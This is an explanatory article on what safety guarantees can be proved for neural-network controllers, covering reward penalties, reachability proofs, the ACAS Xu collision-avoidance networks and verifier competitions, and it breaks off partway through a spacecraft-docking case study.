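# What a learned robot or driving policy can be guaranteed never to do

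## What it means for a learned controller never to do something

A learned controller is a program that operates a machine and was trained rather than written rule by rule. It is usually built around a neural network, a long series of multiplications and simple threshold operations whose numerical settings, called weights, are determined by training. Such networks fly drones, move robot arms and drive cars. Engineers can read every weight, but reading them does not reveal what the machine will do in a situation nobody has tried, let alone what it will never do. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, count this opacity among the main obstacles to proving anything about such systems.

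The policy is the function that the network computes. It takes in what the machine senses and outputs an action. In a car, the input might be a camera image and the current speed, and the output a steering angle and a brake pressure. Each action helps determine the next input, because the car moves and the camera then faces a slightly different street. This cycle repeats, often ten or more times a second. Most other uses of neural networks need one call per task (one photograph in, one label out), whereas a controller calls its network at every time step, as Landers and Doryab point out.

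Engineers train a policy by imitation learning, reinforcement learning, or a mix of the two. In imitation learning, the network copies recorded demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it starts by acting more or less at random and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. For a small problem, a table could hold the value of each action in each state. Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ states and a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network generalises from its training situations and returns an action for every input, including inputs unlike those in training.

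### Why a penalty in training guarantees nothing afterwards

Subtracting points for a behaviour is the obvious way to train a policy out of it, but this only discourages the behaviour, because points earned elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses 500 for a collision. If it crashes halfway through a two-kilometre trip, it still scores 500, which is more than the zero it would score by staying parked.

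Published research contains real examples of this. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out the scores for nine reward functions from papers on learned driving. Seven of the nine gave more points to a drive with a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. Knox and colleagues then asked how rare crashes would have to be before driving scored better than staying put. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American teenager, and the strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where that standard is unfair.)

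A designer can try to prevent failure by raising the penalty for it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a machine with deterministic dynamics, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever failure is still avoidable. The proof covers exactly optimal controllers, but training produces approximate ones, and the paper leaves the approximation error aside. Massiani and colleagues add that designers often cannot compute how large the penalty has to be, and that an arbitrarily large one may hamper the exploration that learning depends on.

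Other variants of the method give weaker guarantees. *CSPO* (2026) notes that when the penalty grows smoothly with the size of the violation, the penalised problem typically matches the original only as the penalty goes to infinity. Many training methods also deliberately keep some randomness in the policy's actions. For these, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves an approximate form of safety, in which a large enough penalty meets any tolerance above zero but not zero itself.

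*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compared policies trained with a low and a high penalty on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each and 1,000 test episodes per run. In the first task, a vehicle had to follow a weaving line that at times led out of its lane. It stayed within its safety limits in 1.8% of episodes with the low penalty and in all episodes with the high penalty. In the second task, a drone had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling too low for the full loop. It stayed within its limits in 47.3% of episodes with the low penalty and 99.9% with the high penalty, where the worst breach of the ceiling was four millimetres.

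So a heavy penalty can work very well, although it reduces performance (the high-penalty vehicle strayed about twice as far from its line as the low-penalty one). But the only reason it gives to believe the next episode will be safe is that the earlier ones were. The same method produced no violations on one task and a few on the other, and nothing in the training indicated which result to expect.

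Yun and colleagues' method adds a runtime filter after the network, which replaces any action after which a prepared recovery manoeuvre would no longer work. With the filter, 100% of episodes were safe in both tasks, a result backed by a proof. When they removed it from the finished drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell to zero. The guarantee came from the filter and the equations of motion its designers assumed, not from the learned weights.

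Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that a policy can overfit demonstrations just as it can exploit a badly chosen reward, and that neither demonstrations nor rewards guarantee its behaviour.

### An output, a state in a model, an event in the world

"The robot will never do that" can be a claim about the network's numerical output, a state in a mathematical model, or something that happens to a person. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

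Suppose a manufacturer wants no joint motor ever to receive a command above a certain torque. One line of code after the network can guarantee this by reducing any larger value to the limit. This clamp works for every input and any network weights, provided only that the line runs correctly and the motor follows the command.

A ban is harder to verify when it depends on circumstances. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a small robot that can go forward, left or right and measures distances with a laser scanner. When an obstacle is directly ahead, "forward" is forbidden. Because the scanner is slightly noisy, the check has to cover a region of possible readings around the nominal one. It succeeds if "left" or "right" outscores "forward" for every reading in that region. The region contains infinitely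 many readings, and exact checking can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Still, this is an open-loop property, because it concerns a single decision of the network and not the motion that follows.

An open-loop proof does not rule out a collision. The robot could still creep into the obstacle by alternating between left and right, each of which is permitted, or it could approach too fast to avoid it. Massiani and colleagues stress that some states are not yet failures but make failure unavoidable. For example, a car at motorway speed ten metres from a wall will crash whatever the controller does, because the mistake was made several seconds earlier.

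Proving that the machine never reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision, requires a model of how it moves, meaning a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. The claim is then a closed-loop property, because it covers the policy and the machine acting on each other over time. One common way to prove it is to compute the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from a given set of starting states, and show that it contains no collision. The exact set is rarely computable, so the tools compute a somewhat larger one. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, explains that the excess accumulates from step to step, so these proofs cover only a limited time ahead.

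Analysing a network together with the motion it controls raises problems that checking the network alone does not. *Closing the Loop* (2026) sorts existing methods by how they handle this combination. Some analyse the network and the dynamics separately, which allows fast tools for the network but requires reasoning across two different kinds of description. Others describe the network in the terms that control engineers use for the dynamics, and so cannot use the fast tools. The results so far reflect these difficulties. According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that compute reachable sets step by step need highly accurate, deterministic models, and researchers have demonstrated them mostly on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

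A proof that a car will never hit a child is about states in a mathematical model. Applying it to a real street requires the camera image to correspond to what is there, but no formula describes what image a camera will produce from a given scene. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a surrogate, a second model that produces images from states, as *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the bounds on the vehicle's next position depend on bounds on the images the surrogate can produce. If a low sun behind a child in a dark coat yields an image outside those bounds, the proof is still valid but does not cover that situation.

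The brakes must also grip as the model assumes, and the child must move in a way the model allows for. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that a correct result about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the same network runs on a real processor, which rounds numbers and may add them in a different order. The claim about the child therefore depends on everything the claim about the model does, and on many other conditions that no theorem establishes.

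### The forms a guarantee can take

Written out, the claims that engineers make for learned controllers mostly have one of four forms. In what follows, π is the policy.

A guarantee **for all inputs** means that, for every input x in a stated set X, the action π(x) is not forbidden. The obstacle example has this form.

**A guarantee for all starting states and all time** means that for every starting state s₀ in a stated set and every time t ≥ 0, the state sₜ is not unsafe. Many proofs show this only up to some final time T.

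Under a **probabilistic guarantee**, the chance that the system enters an unsafe state at some point between times 0 and T is at most ε. ε is meaningless without the period, because a risk that is tolerable for an hour may be intolerable for a year.

A **statistical bound** is calculated from the number of failures in n trials. It states with confidence 1 − δ that the true failure rate is at most ε, which means that the method of calculation produces a false bound in no more than a fraction δ of cases. People easily confuse ε, which describes the machine, with δ, which describes the evidence. "99% confidence" does not mean that the machine works 99% of the time.

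Each form needs something to be true of the sensors, the dynamics, the other people and machines nearby, and the software.

| Form | Sensors | Dynamics | Other agents | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | Whenever the situation arises, the reading falls inside X | No assumption | No assumption beyond what the readings contain | The installed network gives the same outputs as the one in the proof |
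| All starting states, all time | Errors stay within a fixed bound at every step | The equations, with their allowance for disturbances, cover the real motion | Everything others might do lies inside a stated set | As above, and every action arrives on time |
| Probability at most ε over a period | Errors follow a stated probability law or stay within a bound | Disturbances follow a stated probability law | Behaviour follows a stated probability law | As above, or faults have a stated probability |
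| Confidence 1 − δ from n trials | Same sensors and conditions as in the trials | No equations, but the same machine in the same state of repair | Same mix of behaviour as in the trials | Same version as in the trials |

The entry about timing is easy to overlook. Yun and colleagues' proof, for instance, assumes that each command stays constant until the next one, and it holds for continuous motion only if the controller runs fast enough.

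The guarantee in the bottom row requires no model, but it does require the future to resemble the trials. A software update or a move to a snowier city is enough to break that assumption. Manganaris and colleagues nevertheless expect research to move towards probabilistic guarantees for robots outside the laboratory, because certainty about future events is almost never available there. That seems right, though such guarantees depend on how the probabilities are chosen.

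### From one decision to one hour

Verification tools often give the probability of an error per decision, but a person standing next to the machine cares about the probability per hour. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a wrong action. It makes 10 × 3,600 = 36,000 decisions in an hour. The chance that none of them produces a wrong action is (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.965, so the chance of at least one wrong action is about 3.5% per hour and 25% over an eight-hour shift. To reach one in a million per hour, the chance per decision would have to be about 3 in 100 billion.

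Independence is a poor assumption for a controller. Two camera images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if one causes a wrong action, the next probably does too. Taken alone, this clustering helps, because the same number of wrong actions falls into fewer hours. In the extreme case, where every action in an affected hour is wrong, only one hour in a million contains any wrong actions. Adding the error probabilities of all the actions in an hour gives a ceiling of 3.6% on the chance that the hour contains a wrong action. This ceiling holds however the errors are correlated, provided that the one-in-a-million figure holds at every moment of operation.

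That proviso is the main weakness, because testers usually obtain the figure from one set of inputs and the policy in use produces another. Marzari and colleagues make this central to their survey, noting that a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters, so errors can accumulate. A slightly wrong turn puts the robot somewhere unusual, where training data were thin and another error is more likely. If ten seconds of glare raise the error rate to 1% per decision, the chance of at least one wrong action in those ten seconds is 63%, whatever the average over the test set. However, a wrong action lasting a tenth of a second often does no harm, because the next decision corrects it. The hourly figure is therefore a rate of forbidden actions, and converting it to a collision rate requires a closed-loop analysis or a record of actual operation.

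### Three axes for comparing results

Marzari and colleagues classify the field by paradigm, temporal scope and strength of guarantee, which helps in comparing dissimilar results. Formal methods aim at a proof covering every case, while probabilistic methods bound or estimate a likelihood. The temporal scope is either a single step or many. The strength of the guarantee depends on whether the method is sound or complete. A sound method never classifies a system as safe when it is unsafe within the stated model, and a complete method also confirms every true property. Many fast tools are sound but not complete, so they sometimes return "unknown" for a safe policy.

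All but three of the entries in the survey's comparison of tools deal with single steps. Only one of those three counts as formal, and it uses a control-theoretic certificate (a function of the state whose properties prove long-run behaviour). Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step methods. The survey's labels are somewhat coarse. For example, it lists NNV, a long-established tool, as single-step, but *Vancomycert* and Manganaris and colleagues both describe its use on closed-loop systems.

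Work on aircraft collision avoidance has produced formal results about single decisions, and work on spacecraft docking has produced a formal result about all future time. The survey covers checks on a trained policy before deployment, so it excludes the mileage record of a robotaxi fleet. The same axes still apply to that record, which gives probabilistic evidence about many steps, with its strength limited by the number of miles driven.

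None of the axes measures how closely the model matches real roads. A sound proof about a simplified car in simulation ranks higher on strength than a statistical bound from real roads, but a pedestrian may have better reason to rely on the statistical bound. Marzari and colleagues list this mismatch between model and reality as an open problem, along with rare events over long periods. They also leave open whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the policy with one model of its surroundings, or a whole set of possible surroundings.

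## Aircraft collision avoidance: single decisions proved, the whole system shown unsafe

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it takes in the position and motion of a nearby aircraft and issues one of five advisories: a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which requests no turn. The neural networks from an early prototype became one of the most widely used tests for verification methods. Researchers have proved many properties of the networks' individual decisions, but others have found complete flights in which the same networks steer an aircraft into a collision.

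The advisories originally came from a lookup table. Its designers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a probabilistic decision problem in which collisions and needless alerts are both penalized. They solved it by dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each situation from the values of the situations that can follow. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) gives the size of the initial tables as hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thinned them out to about 2 gigabytes, still a lot for certified aircraft computers.

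*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype that replaced this table with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. An advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers picked nine values for the time and trained one network for each pairing of these with the five possible previous advisories. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes the other five quantities and returns a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

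The networks were trained to imitate a table, much as other policies imitate human demonstrations, rather than by reinforcement learning. But like many policies from reinforcement learning, they take in the state and output a score for each action, and Marzari and colleagues include them in their comparison of tools for such policies. They are also unusually well suited to verification, because they have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, and an engineer can write down what the output should be in at least some situations. There was also a practical need for verification. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the simulated points.

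### How a verifier searches for a forbidden output

The networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. To prove that no input in some region produces a forbidden output, an engineer gives the verifier the opposite claim, that some input does. The verifier turns the weights into equations, adds the limits on the inputs and the description of the forbidden output, and searches for numbers that satisfy them all. If it finds some, they form a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. If it proves that none exist, the property holds.

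The ReLU units make this search hard. If each unit were fixed as either active (passing its input on) or inactive (returning zero), the network would reduce to a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could solve the problem efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore calculate bounds that rule out most combinations and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

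A network with two units can illustrate both steps. Take y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x from 0 to 2, and suppose that y must never exceed 1.5. The crudest method passes intervals through the network. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. So y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but don't settle whether y can exceed 1.5. The method treats the two terms as independent, so it reaches 2 by setting x to 2 in the first term and to 1 or less in the second.

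The verifier next splits on the second unit. The first needs no split because x is never negative, so that unit is always active. If x is at most 1, the second unit returns zero and y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is at least 1, the second unit is active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together the two cases give the true range, 0 to 1, so the property holds. This works only because the calculation kept the expressions x and x − 1. Plain intervals would give a range of 0 to 2 in the second case, and the verifier would have to cut the input into ever smaller pieces to approach the true range.

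Before splitting, most of the best current tools try a method that takes less computation, which is to enclose each unit between two straight lines. For x from 0 to 2, ReLU(x − 1) is never less than x − 1 and never more than x/2. Hence y = x − ReLU(x − 1) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 ≥ 0, which gives the exact range without any split. Zero would also be a valid lower line, but it would only give y ≤ x ≤ 2, so much of the tools' work is choosing good lines. In a large network, the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer, and the verifier eventually has to split.

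Reluplex instead gives every unit one variable for its input and one for its output, allows the two to be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies while the simplex method adjusts everything else. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined all the others. They also tested five existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, and none of the others answered more than three.

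### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues prove that the problem the verifier has to solve is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. A fast method that worked for every ReLU network could be used to solve every other NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

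The proof turns a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters meets all of them. Write true as 1, false as 0 and "not C" as 1 − C. For a condition with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU unit computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1; otherwise y is 0. With n conditions, the y values sum to n exactly when the choice meets every condition, so the network can output n if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Extra units have to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. For instance, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the ends of that range.

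The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. On the collision avoidance networks, the nested splits in Reluplex went no deeper than 69 levels on average for any property, far below the 300 units. But nobody can tell beforehand how hard a given network will be to verify, so a developer who plans to rely on a proof has to allow for not getting one.

### What Reluplex proved, and what it refuted

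Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties as exact numerical limits on inputs and outputs. The times below are totals over all networks for which Reluplex finished.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Holds on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23 hours |
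| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds on all | 8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds on all | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away, not ahead: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
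| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 checks, counting each network separately, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The finished checks took about ten days of computing. Property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed that its network can receive, and the tool could not finish checking a region that large.

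The failures of property 2 came from a fault in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is 17 kilometres away. Katz and colleagues later concluded that this behaviour was acceptable. Property 8 exposed a real defect, an input for which the network and the lookup table disagreed. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

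Katz and colleagues also tested whether small errors in the inputs could change an advisory. They picked five situations arbitrarily and let every input vary by up to a given amount. The advisory stayed the same for variations of up to 0.1 in three of the situations, but a variation of 0.05 was enough to change it in the other two. The longest check took about four hours and covered one network and the inputs near one point.

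### Rounding errors in the verifier and in the aircraft

The Reluplex algorithm is provably sound, but the implementation that produced the 130 proofs may not be, because it uses floating-point numbers, which keep only about 16 digits. Solvers of this kind normally calculate with exact fractions, but Reluplex may need millions of steps for a single network, and exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues write that this increases confidence in all these results but does not guarantee soundness.

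The network on board also rounds its numbers, which is the difficulty behind Szász and colleagues' proof. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) have since reported a related problem from a yearly contest between verifiers, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In some cases, the same input to the same network gave different outputs on different hardware, violating the property on one machine and satisfying it on another. Whether the network is safe for such an input therefore depends on the computer it runs on. The organisers had not noticed this in any earlier year.

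These differences are tiny, and a safety margin can cover them. If a verifier proves that the forbidden advisory always scores at least 0.01 worse than the best one, rounding errors of a millionth cannot reverse the order. Someone still has to establish how large the installed network's rounding errors can get.

### Searching backwards from a collision

None of the ten properties refers to a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the complete system, networks and moving aircraft together, prevents collisions over its whole operating range. That range covers speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 110 to 1,300 km/h) for the aircraft using the system, intruder speeds of 0 to 1,200 feet per second, and all directions of approach.

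Bak and Tran analyzed the system under ideal conditions. They assumed that the sensors are perfect and that the aircraft follows each advisory at once, turning at exactly the stated rate. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. It counts as unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision. The analysis checks for this once a second. Real conditions would be much harder, but Bak and Tran argue that the system should at least be safe under ideal ones.

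Their method changes the controller slightly by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network, at first in steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states in one cell of the grid then give the network the same input, so running the network once determines the advisory for the whole cell. Verification does not require analyzing the ReLU units, so the size and type of the network hardly matter. The number of inputs must be small, however, because each additional input multiplies the number of cells.

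The search works backwards from collisions. Bak and Tran divided all unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces by position, heading, the two speeds, the advisory in force and whether the aircraft were closing vertically. For each piece, the program runs the equations of motion backwards to compute exactly the states one second earlier. It runs the networks on the grid cells among those states and keeps the cells where the network would have issued that piece's advisory. Then it goes back another second. If no predecessors remain, no flight can end in that piece. If the chain reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the program has found a complete flight from a legitimate start to a collision.

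It usually found one in less than a minute. That was a collision of the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed the flight with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft collided again. They describe four such flights:

- A slow aircraft gets an order to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but it cannot get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix this.
- An intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from its path. The system orders a turn that takes the aircraft back into that path.
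- An aircraft at 964.1 feet per second collides with an intruder that was 75 seconds away from its altitude when the encounter began.
- The aircraft collides after 159 seconds with an intruder at only 390.1 feet per second. A few seconds before the end, the advisory jumps from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the angle to the intruder wraps around from −180 to +180 degrees. The direction has barely changed, but the number entering the network has jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause.

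The approach from behind is the most worrying of these, because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. Developers often judge a collision avoidance system by running many simulations with and without it and comparing the number of near collisions. A system can do very well on that measure and still cause some collisions.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove the system safe, and succeeded when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a grid twice as fine in position and speed, the proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof applies only to the system with rounding. As Bak and Tran note, the original networks could still fail where the rounded version is safe, although a developer could install the rounding step and fly the proved version. The speed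 range is a larger limitation, because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, which is faster than an airliner cruises, and few unmanned aircraft come near it. The system was unsafe just below that range, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

Bak and Tran examined the networks but not the table, so their results do not show whether the compression introduced these faults or the networks copied them from the table. Their results also concern an early prototype.

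### How rarely random simulation finds the failures

To compare their search with ordinary testing, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same favourable assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, there were about 17 collisions per batch on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters. More than nine in ten of these batches would therefore have contained no collisions.

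The simulated collisions were all similar. In the same-altitude collisions, the own aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder averaged 998. The own aircraft never flew faster than 452.3 feet per second in those collisions, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision in which it flew at 881.6. A tester with only the simulations might have concluded that the problem affected only very slow aircraft.

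These rates do not estimate the risk in real air traffic, because Bak and Tran drew all speeds and directions with equal probability. An earlier evaluation used realistic encounters with sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, and put the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. That figure is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it cannot separate collisions caused by noise from those caused by the advisories. The backward search isolates collisions caused by the advisories by assuming there is no noise.

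Sheikhi and Bak later let the intruder turn. In a million encounters with every variable drawn at random and both aircraft at the same altitude, 0.0008% ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight. (This reads their figures as percentages, following the column headings, although a caption describes them as collisions per million.) When the intruder flew in a constant turn, the rate was 50 to 75 times higher, depending on the direction and sharpness of the turn. They also point out that an intruder can always force a collision if it is faster than the own aircraft and deliberately steers towards it, so no controller can be proved safe in all encounters.

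### Why true properties did not prevent collisions

The proofs by Katz and colleagues are consistent with the collisions found by Bak and Tran. Property 3, for example, applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead on a nearly opposite course, with the own aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second, during which a strong turn moves the own aircraft about 20 feet to the side. If both are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network outputs. Property 5 applies at distances of 250 to 400 feet and equal altitude, where the near collision has already happened by Bak and Tran's definition.

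The properties also don't cover most of the situations in which the system fails. Katz and colleagues checked only properties 1 to 4 on more than one network, and all four require the aircraft's own speed to be at least 980 feet per second. The highest own speed that Bak and Tran cite for a collision is 964.1 feet per second. Since speed is constant in their model, none of the four properties applies at any point in that flight or the slower ones. Properties 5 to 10 concern one network each, and four of them (6, 7, 8 and 10) guard against needless turns.

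A longer list of properties would help only up to a point. Whether a left turn is correct twenty seconds before two aircraft meet depends on where the next twenty advisories will take them. A different network may issue each advisory, because the choice of network depends on the previous one. Specifying the correct advisory for every state would require already having solved the collision avoidance problem. The requirement that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other is much easier to state, but it is a property of the closed loop.

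Simpler versions of the whole system have been proved safe. Bak and Tran mention an earlier analysis of a related system with smaller networks and both speeds fixed, which took 227 processor-hours. With the same fixed speeds, their own method proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours, though the earlier method could also allow for sensor errors and pilot delay. Sheikhi and Bak wrote in 2023 that they believed existing tools could not verify the original networks over the full range of speeds and positions.

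### What verifiers can handle now

Progress on single decisions has been much faster. The 2025 competition included the ten properties again, now with the first four checked on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 questions with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered all 186: α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois; NeuralSAT, from George Mason University; and nnenum, from Stony Brook University. They found that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools now use the same method. They bound each unit's output between straight lines, split the problem where necessary, and run thousands of these calculations in parallel on graphics processors.

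The networks in the competition ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million, and included image classifiers and small vision transformers. The collision avoidance networks have about 13,000 weights, while general-purpose robot policies are far larger than any network in the competition, with billions. The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Three tools solved every question about a set of image-generating networks with up to 68 million weights, but those questions involved only five inputs. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights and 3,072 inputs, α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, settled 129 of 200 questions.

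One group of questions concerned a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The verifiers analysed it together with a second network that generates the camera images, which reduced the input to four numbers, and six of the seven tools answered all 60 questions. Another group tested whether an indoor robot's image classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves. One tool answered all 100 of those questions, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so a 100% score in such a contest means little without knowing how large the input regions were.

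Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition rules require a tool that reports a violation to supply the input, which the organisers then run through the network. Nobody checks a report that a property holds unless another tool finds a counterexample. Under the strict rule, which accepts only counterexamples that also work on the organisers' own machine, the organisers counted 62 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main part of the competition. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth for rounding made more counterexamples valid and raised the count to 495. SobolBox accounts for 437 of the 495. It samples inputs instead of proving anything, and its developer describes its positive answers as unsound. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results or missing counterexamples under either rule.

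The remaining errors are more troubling because they come from tools that people use for proofs. On the 200 questions about image classifiers, the tool NNV reported that the property held in 190 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 questions. The strict count gives NNV no errors, and the tolerant count gives it 19. NNV's developers say that they have added a method with only probabilistic guarantees for larger networks, which may explain the conflict. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that an independent program can check. Until they do, a manufacturer that relies on a verifier would be wise to run a second one.

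Knowing all the inputs that lead to a forbidden action helps a developer repair a policy more than knowing that one exists. Marzari and colleagues call finding them all enumeration. It is harder than finding a single counterexample because it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. On a network for VCAS, a related system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method, PREMAP, mapped 90.8% of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe, which uses sampling and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, mapped 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

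The survey gives no exact results for the other policies, and the approximate ones took longer. PREMAP mapped 75.5% of the unsafe inputs in 32 seconds for balancing a pole on a cart, 75.1% in 85 seconds for landing a simulated spacecraft, and 78.7% in 656 seconds for an aircraft joining a formation. RF-ProVe reached 90% on the formation task in 66 seconds, with an error of 0.3%. A developer can use such a map to decide where to collect more training data. A filter that blocked only the mapped inputs would still let through between a tenth and a quarter of the unsafe ones.

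## Spacecraft docking: a proof for all future time, inside a model

Proofs about single decisions did not stop the collision avoidance networks from steering aircraft into each other, but for some small learned controllers, a proof can cover the whole sequence of decisions. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained networks to dock one spacecraft with another. They proved that from any starting position in a square 22 metres wide, the spacecraft arrives without ever breaking a speed limit. The proof covers any number of steps, whereas proofs with reachable sets usually cover only a fixed number. However, it holds only if the spacecraft moves exactly as its equations of motion predict.

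### The docking task

The approaching spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms and thrusters that push with up to 1 newton in each of two directions, x and y. The spacecraft it approaches stays at the origin of the coordinates, which travel with it around the Earth once every 102 minutes. With u and w for the speeds along x and y, and F and G for the two thrusts, the equations of motion are

acceleration along x = 2nw + 3n²x + F/12

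acceleration along y = −2nu + G/12

where n is 0.001027 radians per second. They are a standard linear approximation for two objects close together in orbit. At this range the orbital terms hardly matter. A speed of 0.2 metres per second adds about 0.0004 m/s² through them, while full thrust adds 0.083 m/s². The spacecraft moves much like a puck on ice, and it needs thrust to stop.

The spacecraft may never go faster than 0.2 metres per second plus 2n times its distance from the target, or 0.22 metres per second at a distance of ten metres. Full thrust along one axis takes it from rest to that speed in less than three seconds. A state is also unsafe if the spacecraft is more than a metre outside the starting square, which keeps the verifier's search region finite. The goal is a square 0.7 metres wide around the target.

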